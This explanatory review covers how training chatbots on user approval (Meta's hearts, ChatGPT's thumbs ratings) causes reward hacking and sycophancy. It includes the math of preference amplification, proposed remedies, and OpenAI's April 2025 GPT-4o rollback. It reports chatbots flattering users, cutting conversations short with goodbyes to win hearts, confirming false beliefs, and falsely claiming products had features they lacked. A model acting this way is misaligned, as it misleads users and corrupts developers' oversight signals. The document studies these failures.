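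The reward model started from Llama 3 8B. When given two answers from later conversations, one with a heart and one without, it scored the answer with the heart higher 85% of the time. To test whether it could also compare chatbots, the researchers had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the predicted scores for each version. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts, which Meta had measured when it tested the versions on real users.

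That correlation is a good reason to use the reward model to screen new versions before release. It is a weaker reason to use the reward model as a training target, because the researchers had not trained any of the ten versions directly to win hearts, and training against a reward model tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

They then trained three versions of a larger model, Llama 3 70B, with the method from *The Perfect Blend*. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four answers and learned from the one with the highest score. All three versions used weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and differed only in the weight for predicted hearts.

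| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to hostile prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the ranking of the four answers to each hearts prompt did not depend on their helpfulness. On these prompts, the model had to apply what it had learned about helpfulness from other prompts, and it did so only partly.

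For the live test, Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each group sent at least a million prompts. Per million answers, the baseline would receive about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version about 1,097 and the aggressive version about 1,280. Chance alone would typically make two such counts differ by 45 to 50 hearts, so the aggressive version's lead of 280 is very unlikely to be luck. The moderate version's lead of 97 is about twice the typical chance difference.

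This calculation, like the significance test by Han and colleagues, treats every prompt as independent. But one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts, and Meta assigned whole users rather than individual prompts to each version, so the real uncertainty is larger. The moderate version's gain might not be statistically significant in a test that allowed for this. The reward model had also predicted bigger improvements, with average scores rising by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one.

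Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between helpfulness scores have a clear meaning. The helpfulness model was trained on paired comparisons, so a difference of d means that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring answer with probability σ(d). By that measure, raters would choose the baseline's answer over the moderate version's about 52% of the time, and over the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. The aggressive version's loss is noticeable, but smaller than "16%" suggests.

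The chatbot's tone changed most. It became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while the length of its answers hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. The chatbot also started trying to end conversations. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, a user who had just said hello got a reply saying how nice it had been to chat. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye.

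The model said goodbye more often because messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, which people often leave as they finish a conversation. But the extra goodbyes explain little of the 28% increase in hearts. Even if messages containing "bye" had remained twice as likely to receive one, raising their share of answers from 0.72% to 2.8% would have increased hearts by only about 2%. Most of the increase must have come from something else, such as the warmer tone or other ways of closing a conversation.

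### Limiting the reward

To address this, the researchers tried several weights and kept the one with the best balance. They preferred the moderate version, in which they saw no obvious reward hacking. Its lower weight reduced the problem but did not remove it. Its answers still contained "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline's, and it too asked half as many follow-up questions.

Han and colleagues also suggest requiring high helpfulness first. The chatbot would get credit for a predicted heart only if its answer passed a threshold for helpfulness:

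reward = predicted chance of a heart, if helpfulness ≥ t

reward = 0, otherwise

They expected this to allow a goodbye when the user was leaving but not in reply to "hello". They did not test it, but work on mathematics offers encouraging evidence. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models at NVIDIA with one reward for correct answers and another for keeping them short. Brevity was much easier to learn. Halving the weight of the brevity reward barely changed how often the models exceeded the length limit, so a lower weight did not reliably make correctness the priority.

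When Liu and colleagues rewarded brevity only in correct answers, the accuracy of a model trained with their own method rose from 53.1% to 57.7% on a hard competition exam, but the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Adjusting the weight had more predictable effects after this change. *ReCode* (2025) uses a similar rule for programming, giving a model credit for good reasoning only if its code passes the tests.

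A chatbot is a harder case because its helpfulness score is itself a prediction of what paid raters would prefer, whereas a program can check a mathematical answer. A threshold would probably stop goodbyes in the middle of a conversation, because raters can easily see that these are unhelpful. It would do less to stop flattery that raters also enjoy or false statements that they fail to notice.

Nie and colleagues were more cautious with Meta's character chatbots. They decided that user-signal models were too easy to exploit to serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, so they used them only as extra scores when choosing which sampled answers to include in fine-tuning data. They relied mainly on a reward model trained on paid annotators' comparisons. Of the five user signals they tried, they kept only continued conversation and the thumbs-up. This lets users' reactions influence training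 without directing it, which seems safer given how the aggressive version behaved.

### What the heart rate leaves out

How often users give a response a heart is a weak measure of its accuracy. Users did give hearts to factual answers that seemed correct, but the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone.

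A higher heart rate also doesn't mean that more people will keep using the product. The researchers chose hearts partly because they are linked to retention, but the link is far too weak to support that conclusion. An increase of 10 percentage points in the heart rate was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The aggressive version raised the rate by 0.028 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.128%. Even if hearts caused people to stay, this would raise the odds of retention by only about 0.02%.

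The live test also counted hearts per prompt, a rate that can rise simply because the chatbot ends conversations early. Suppose a conversation normally lasts ten prompts and has a 1% chance of ending with a heart. That is one heart per 1,000 prompts. If the chatbot's goodbyes cut conversations to eight prompts, the rate becomes one heart per 800 prompts, a gain of 25%, although users leave no more hearts than before. Shorter conversations could therefore explain some of the 28% gain, and counting hearts per user would show how much.

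## Why does training on approval make a model more agreeable?

Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye because users tended to leave hearts on goodbyes. A chatbot can learn to agree with users in the same way if they tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Studies of ratings suggest they do, although the preference is usually small and depends on who is rating and what the user said. Even a small preference can change a model a lot, because training amplifies it.

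### Do people rate agreement higher?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to what the user already believed. The researchers estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen. No single feature changed it by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

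The same paper found far stronger effects in finished chatbots. When the researchers told Claude 1.3 "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. A preference of a few percentage points seems too weak to cause this, so either something amplified it or the behaviour also had other causes.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a larger analysis from Meta, suggests that the preference is less consistent. It used a language model to grade how far answers agreed with the user in three sets of human comparisons: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, which holds votes by visitors to a website that compares models; and Community Alignment, which holds choices by annotators in five countries. The differences below are in percentage points.

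| Dataset | Chosen answer agreed more | Chosen answer agreed less | Difference | Difference for mistaken claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie, with both answers agreeing with the user to the same degree. People also often preferred agreement when the user was right. In Chatbot Arena, for example, the difference was 14.2 points for correct factual claims.

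Chatbot Arena most closely resembles deployment feedback, because its voters are real users of a public site rather than paid raters, and its results are the most worrying. Voters leaned towards agreement by 23.4 points when the user had made a mistaken moral claim, though that figure may be imprecise because Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported any category with more than 100 examples, and this one may have had few more than that. The voters' overall lean towards agreement grew from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high. Among the HH-RLHF crowdworkers, it shrank from 12.5 points to 2.9 as the stakes rose.

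None of these comparisons can establish that people chose an answer because it agreed with them, since two answers to the same question differ in many ways. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) varied agreement deliberately in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in one of four disputes, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to either endorse or disapprove of users' actions.

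The table gives the effect of endorsement on ratings from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined dispute, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source also varied (801 people) | Real dispute, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would come back for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
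| Willing to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People who were told they were right rated the reply higher and became less willing to repair the relationship. Making the reply warm or machine-like did not significantly change their ratings of its quality. Participants thought less of a reply when the researchers said it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

These experiments are the best evidence that agreement itself earns approval, but they have two limitations. Every reply either endorsed or disapproved, so Cheng and colleagues can't say how people would rate a reply that took their side seriously but disagreed with part of it. Also, nobody had judged who was right in the real disputes discussed in the live chats, and some participants probably were right and had good reason to prefer the chatbot that agreed with them.

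### What Claude's users approved of

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by Mrinank Sharma, who led the 2023 study, analysed more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers used an automatic classifier to look for conversations that might distort what users believed, how they judged things, or what they did. The patterns included Claude confirming elaborate stories of persecution, calling someone's partner "toxic", and writing romantic messages for people to send word for word.

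For all three kinds of risk, the share of thumbs-ups was above the average for rated conversations. When there were signs that the harm had actually happened, approval depended on the kind of harm. It was well below average if users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its judgement of someone, often because they had come to regret it. Some said of a message they had sent that "it wasn't me". But approval remained above average if users had come to believe something false.

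The low ratings from people with regrets were to be expected, since regret was often what led the classifier to flag the conversation. The result for false beliefs is more informative, because a user who has accepted a false story about their colleagues, unlike one who regrets a message, does not know that anything went wrong and may be grateful for the story.

Sharma and colleagues interpret this result cautiously. They treated each rating as a verdict on the whole conversation, so the user may have liked some other part of it. For example, someone who asked for a message to send may have clicked thumbs-up because it was well written. They also don't know how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. Differences between subjects don't seem to explain the result, since the patterns were similar across all of them. Still, the result is a correlation among people who chose to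 rate, so the controlled experiments are stronger evidence of cause.

### How training multiplies a small preference

An agreeable answer to the café plan praises it, and a frank one raises the problem of the rent. Suppose the model starts out giving the agreeable answer 20% of the time, and users give a thumbs-up to 60% of the agreeable answers and 55% of the frank ones.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty trades a higher reward R against the cost, weighted by β, of moving the policy π away from the starting model π_ref. Take two possible answers to the same prompt, a and b. Moving a little probability from b to a changes the average reward in proportion to R(a) − R(b). It also changes the penalty, in proportion to

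β × { log[π(a) / π_ref(a)] − log[π(b) / π_ref(b)] }

As long as the gain in reward is larger than the added penalty, it pays to keep moving probability towards a. The best policy is the one at which the two are equal. Setting them equal and rearranging gives

π(a) / π(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp[(R(a) − R(b)) / β]

So training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by exp(reward gap / β). Developers usually choose a small β, so even a small reward gap can change the odds a lot.

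For the café, suppose the reward is the log-odds of a thumbs-up, the raw number a user-signal model produces before converting it to a probability. The log-odds are log(0.60/0.40) = 0.405 for the agreeable answer and log(0.55/0.45) = 0.201 for the frank one, a gap of 0.205 when calculated from the unrounded values. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by exp(0.205/0.1), or about 7.75. Those odds rise from 0.25 (20 to 80) to 1.94, so the agreeable answer's share rises from 20% to 66%.

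In this example, nearly half the users who rated a frank answer disliked it, compared with 40% of those who rated an agreeable one. The ratings differed only slightly, yet the model went from usually mentioning the rent to usually leaving it out.

The result depends heavily on β. The agreeable share rises to only 27% when β is 0.5, but to 94% when β is 0.05. It also depends on the scale of the reward. If the developer used the probability of a thumbs-up as the reward instead of its log-odds, the gap would be 0.05 and the share would rise to 29%. Two companies could therefore train on identical ratings and end up with very different chatbots because of settings unrelated to what users want.

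The formula describes the best possible policy, and real training stops before reaching it. The calculation therefore indicates the direction and roughly how strongly training pushes a model toward agreeableness, but it doesn't predict how any particular product will behave.

### When a second reward holds agreement back

Developers rarely train on user approval alone. Suppose the café chatbot also has a primary reward, based on paid raters and accuracy checks, that is 0.15 lower for the agreeable answer than for the frank one. If β is 0.1, training on this reward alone multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by exp(−1.5), or about 0.22, so its share falls from 20% to about 5%.

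Now the developer adds the user signal and gives the two rewards equal weight. The gap becomes

0.5 × (−0.15) + 0.5 × 0.205 = 0.027

The combined reward is almost the same for the two answers, but it is now slightly higher for the agreeable one. Training therefore multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by about 1.3, and its share ends at about 25%, five times what it was under the primary reward.

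The change would be obvious to users, who have been talking to the version that agreed 5% of the time. A developer could easily miss it by comparing the new model with the starting model, which agreed 20% of the time and was only slightly less agreeable. OpenAI blamed a similar weakening of the primary reward for the ChatGPT update it withdrew in April 2025.

Smaller weights on the user signal do less damage. At a weight of 10%, the agreeable share is about 7%, and it stays below the starting 20% until the weight reaches about 42%. These figures depend on the invented numbers, and a developer can't find the threshold for a real model without knowing the two reward gaps.

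### What decides the direction

So far every agreeable answer has had the same reward, and so has every frank one. Real answers vary within each group. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the general case (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. For a given prompt, training changes the share of agreeing answers by

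Cov[A, exp(R/β)] / Z

The covariance, Cov, is calculated over the answers that the starting model would give, and Z is the average of exp(R/β) over the same answers. The covariance is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger values of exp(R/β), and then training increases agreement. If it is negative, training reduces agreement. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the KL weight, so their formulas multiply by β where these divide by it.)

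Because A is either 0 or 1, the same change can be written as

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of answers that agree before training, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(R/β) among agreeing and correcting answers. In the café example, p is 0.2, and setting m₀ to 1 makes m₁ 7.75. Z is then 2.35 and the change is 0.46, which raises the share from 20% to 66%, as before.

The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model nearly always agrees or nearly always corrects. If a model almost never endorses a false claim, training on approval will therefore do little to change that, unless the reward gap is very large. Training should do the most harm on false claims that the starting model sometimes endorses and sometimes corrects.

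When training is gentle, meaning that β is large, the condition is simpler, and agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap. A developer can estimate it before training by having the reward model score a sample of both kinds of answer.

Comparing average rewards can mislead when training is stronger. Suppose every agreeable answer gets a reward of 1, while nine in ten frank answers get 0 and one in ten, which is exceptionally good, gets 3. Agreeable answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.3. Under weaker training (β = 2), their share rises from 20% to 23%. Under stronger training (β = 0.5), it falls from 20% to 4%, because the chatbot gives the exceptional frank answers much more often. Similarly, a reward model that gives frank answers higher scores on average, but gives a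 few gushing answers enormous scores, will pass a check of averages and still make the chatbot flatter people.

Shapira and colleagues also traced the mean reward gap back to the raters. They considered the usual kind of reward model, trained on pairs, in an ideal case with unlimited data and preferences that the model can represent exactly. The gap then equals the average log-odds with which raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. This average can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine kinds of comparison out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so gentle training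 would reduce agreement.

They suspect, but did not test, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because people who hold a false belief tend to prefer answers that share it. If so, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users would produce more sycophancy than judgements from paid raters with no stake in the question. Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured answers that agreed with mistaken moral claims, which is consistent with this explanation, but across all claims they favoured agreement slightly less than the HH-RLHF crowdworkers did. The datasets also differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the question.

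### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from the 2023 sycophancy study to test how common a lean towards agreement is. In some, the user suggests a wrong answer, such as that muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise. In others, the user challenges the chatbot's first reply. For each prompt, a model wrote 128 answers, half with instructions to support the user and half with instructions to be accurate. Public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters then scored the answers.

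The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The proportion was similar for all the reward models, including the larger ones.

The researchers then tested whether this lean predicted behaviour. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Raising N has much the same effect as lowering β. As N grew, the chosen answer was more often sycophantic on prompts where the reward model leaned towards agreement, and less often on the rest. Across the full set of prompts, a model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the model it started from.

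This supports the theory's main prediction, that the sign of the reward gap determines the direction of change. It is weaker evidence about how large the problem is. The two groups of answers came from different instructions, so the supportive ones may also have been more encouraging in tone, and the reward models may have been scoring that tone. The big companies also use larger reward models than these.

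*Who's in Charge?* describes a similar test of a company's own reward model. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that invited Claude to overstep, for instance by confirming a dubious claim or telling the user what to do. Sharma and colleagues kept the 360 that most readily drew such answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and a reward model trained to value helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness picked among them. The share of answers that overstepped did not change much when the reward model chose from up to 32 answers, compared with taking one at random.

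In Shapira's terms, the covariance between overstepping and a high reward was close to zero. Anthropic's reward model did not share the preference for overstepping seen in users' thumbs ratings, which is reassuring, but it did not penalise overstepping either. If a developer added even a modest user signal that favoured such answers, the reward model would do little to counter it. The measurement is rough, because the automatic grader sometimes labelled answers with identical advice differently just because one added a phrase such as "but you know best".

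Factors other than user ratings can make a model agreeable, so a developer who finds that a chatbot has become sycophantic can't assume that ratings are the cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using an automated judge whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with judges whose instructions played those values down. In a separate test of 14 models that involved no training, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points.

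### When is agreement correct?

Agreeing with a user is often correct, as when someone says that the Second World War ended in 1945 or that they prefer quiet cafés. Most people who state a fact in passing have it right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as sycophantic only when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Their grader first classifies the user's claim, for example as valid, refuted, contested among experts, based on religion or values, or about a private experience that nobody else can check. It then rates how far the answer goes along with the claim.

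A reward model may learn to value agreement from cases where the user was right. Suppose that four in five users who state a belief are correct. These users give a thumbs-up to 65% of answers that agree with them and 50% of answers that don't. Users who are wrong prefer to be corrected, giving a thumbs-up to 60% of corrections and only 50% of answers that agree.

If a reward model can distinguish users who are right from those who are mistaken, it will learn to favour correcting the mistaken ones. Otherwise, it will learn the average approval rate for each response across both groups. If the chatbot agreed equally often with both groups in the training data, those averages are 62% for agreeing and 52% for disagreeing, a log-odds gap of 0.41. With β at 0.1, training would raise agreement from 20% to 94%, including with the users who had preferred to be corrected.

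So a chatbot can become sycophantic even if no group of users wants it to. The example makes the extreme assumption that the reward model has no information about who is right, but the reward model that Meta trained on hearts was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking how a dataset treats different kinds of claim and reweighting it before training, so that the many cases where the user is right don't outweigh the few where the user is wrong. That seems sensible and is feasible for factual claims, but it is much harder for personal questions, such as who was to blame for an argument between the user and their sister.

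### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction to the reward itself. When the user's belief is false, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees:

corrected reward = R − λA

They prove that the smallest sufficient penalty is

λ = β × log(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if that number is negative. With this penalty, training leaves the share of agreeing answers where it was, and otherwise stays as close as possible to what it would have produced anyway. For the café, λ is 0.1 × log(7.75), or 0.205. This is exactly the reward gap, so the penalty cancels it and the share stays at 20%.

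Working out a separate penalty for every prompt would take a great deal of computation, so they also suggest a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This prevents agreement from increasing on average, although it may still grow on some prompts and shrink on others.

The guarantee is limited because it compares the trained model only with the starting model. In the example with two rewards, the primary reward lowered the agreeable share to 5%, and adding the user signal raised it to 25%. The smallest sufficient penalty, 0.027, would reduce it to 20%, which is still four times the level without the user signal. A penalty of about 0.18 would be needed to return it to 5%.

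The penalty also requires the developer to know when the user is wrong. Suppose a developer can't tell and penalises all agreement by 0.205. If a model agrees with a correct statement 80% of the time, and the rest of the reward is neutral, training would cut that to 34%, so the chatbot would dispute or sidestep most true statements. The test questions that Shapira and colleagues used aren't all clear-cut either. In one, the user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue, and correcting the user would probably help no one.

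Agreement is also hard to detect. People often imply a belief without stating it, and a model can go along with it simply by not questioning it. Training against an imperfect detector may teach the model to agree in ways that the detector misses, which would be another case of reward hacking.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting an agreement score from the reward. So penalties of this kind can work. The main argument for the minimal version is that it preserves more of the benefits of training on feedback, but nobody has yet shown this. For now it looks most useful for factual questions with known answers, where a developer can build a large set of false beliefs and check the results.

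### Asking again later

Another remedy is to have people rate answers later. Users who rate an answer immediately are partly predicting how well its advice will work out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction by sounding optimistic. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried collecting ratings after the outcome instead.

In the main example, a shop customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see the specifications. In ordinary training, the customer rates the conversation as soon as it ends. In the hindsight version, the customer decides what to buy, a second model simulates what happens next, and the customer rates the chatbot after finding out whether the television has 8K. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, so raising false hopes no longer earns a better rating.

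During training, a language model played the customer and simulated the outcomes. When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose throughout training while their purchases got steadily worse. In one example, this chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that none of the options had it.

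Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the conversation before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the item, and the regret rate is based on that choice. Utility is −1 for buying something that lacks the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
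|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people liked the two chatbots about equally. A developer comparing their immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one and might have released the other.

The shop suits this method unusually well because the outcome arrives within minutes, anyone can check it, and a simulator can get it right from the specifications. Effects on sycophancy elsewhere were small. On a separate test, where lower is better, the model scored 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings, and 0.667 after training with hindsight.

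In a live product, the developer could later ask real users how things turned out. This may help, since users who expressed regret in their conversations with Claude gave fewer thumbs-ups. But only people who still use the chatbot and feel like answering would respond. Asking later would also do little about false beliefs, because users who had adopted them still gave Claude above-average ratings.

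Personal advice is even harder to evaluate. A user who decides not to apologise to a friend after a chatbot takes their side may lose the friendship and conclude that the chatbot was right about the friend. A simulator could show the user what might have happened if they had apologised, but it would have to guess the friend's reaction, largely from what the user had said about the friend.

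## What went wrong with ChatGPT in April 2025?

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. The episode is unusually well documented because OpenAI published two accounts and journalists later interviewed people inside the company. The episode is weaker evidence against thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings than many retellings suggest because OpenAI had changed several things at once.

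### The release and the rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI began rolling it out on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched how people used it over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April they started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

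About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It described the model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Other users complained that it kept telling them they were geniuses.

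The cereal café was a joke, but the same answer could harm someone about to borrow money to open one. OpenAI published a second, longer account on 2 May, acknowledging that the model had also reinforced negative emotions and that such behaviour raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

### What OpenAI blamed

OpenAI usually tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one updated model. The April update combined changes to the use of user feedback, memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on a person's earlier conversations) and the freshness of the data, among other things. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

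In its second account, which it called an early assessment, OpenAI gave different causes with different degrees of confidence:

- **All the changes together.** Each "may have played a part". OpenAI believed that in combination they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.
- **The thumbs ratings.** User feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", and this had "likely" amplified the shift.
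- **Memory.** It made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI named the ratings as one probable contributor, but many retellings are more certain. The Decoder reported, without OpenAI's qualifications, that the system for handling thumbs ratings had weakened the main reward signal and that memory had made the effect stronger. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that OpenAI had attributed the sycophancy to overtraining on short-term feedback, specifically thumbs ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's teams found "the culprit", which was giving too much weight to exchanges users liked.

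These versions have some basis. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and mentioned no other cause. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, so its version may rest on more than the published accounts. But neither of OpenAI's accounts includes the experiment needed to settle the matter, which is to train the same update without the thumbs reward and see how sycophantic it is. Testing the thumbs reward alone would not be enough, because its effect depends on how strong the primary reward is.

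It is also unclear whether OpenAI had trained its models on user ratings before this update. In its first account, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a regular part of how it teaches its models, but in its second, it described the ratings as an additional reward signal introduced in this update. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. Both statements could be true if earlier models had learned from ratings in some other way, such as through the choice of fine-tuning examples, but OpenAI doesn't explain this in either account.

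### The earlier version was sycophantic too

The trouble started before the April update, which is the best reason to doubt that the thumbs reward was the whole cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. After the April release, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic.

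One of those was a version from late March, known inside OpenAI as GG. The company restored it on 28 April because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore replaced a very sycophantic model with a less sycophantic one.

If the thumbs reward first appeared in the April update, something else must have made GG too agreeable. Ratings might still have contributed indirectly if OpenAI was already using them in another form.

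The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The reporting covers the spring and summer of 2025, but the April update was live for less than a week, so these cases are evidence about ChatGPT's behaviour over several months and can't show what the new reward signal did.

### Why the checks missed it

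OpenAI checked updates like this one in four ways. Offline evaluations scored the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, personality and so on. Safety evaluations mostly tested whether the model would help malicious users, but also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff talked to the model to see how it felt to use, which the company called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users, comparing thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use.

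The offline evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI's own rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The A/B test also looked good. Four employees told the reporters that the version OpenAI chose, known internally as HH, stood out among a handful of finalists because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

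OpenAI says some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that they were more concerned about tone and style, and that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged". The New York Times reports a clearer warning from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member said the team had found HH off, and the article describes the model as too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI has acknowledged that it had to choose between these doubts and the favourable test results, and that launching because users had liked the model was "the wrong call".

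The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, which had also been part of the reward during training. Any flattery the model had learned from those ratings could also help it pass the test. Flattery can also improve results on other measures, such as return visits and users' choices between answers.

Suppose that one update in five is too flattering, and that flattering updates and good ones both pass the A/B test 90% of the time. The chance that an update is too flattering is then still 20% after it passes. Suppose also that expert testers feel uneasy about 60% of flattering updates but only 20% of good ones. If they feel uneasy about this update, the chance rises from 20% to about 43%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a vague impression from a few people can deserve more weight than a precise result from thousands of users, if that result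 measures something other than flattery.

Many users disliked the model as soon as it was released to everyone, which seems to contradict the A/B test. The people who complained may not have been typical. Another possible explanation is that an A/B test mostly records reactions to separate answers, while a compliment that is pleasant at first may become irritating when repeated. Compliments also lose much of their value when other people post screenshots of the same ones. OpenAI's first account partly supports this second explanation, since the company admitted that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time".

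User feedback did help expose the problem after release, as it was one of the things staff monitored over the weekend. Users can describe a pattern across many conversations in a written complaint, but not with a thumbs-up on one answer.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

The most important promise in OpenAI's second account was to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. In its first account, it had promised to change how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted heavily.

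OpenAI's clearest follow-up was GPT-5, released in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, says the company scored answers for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

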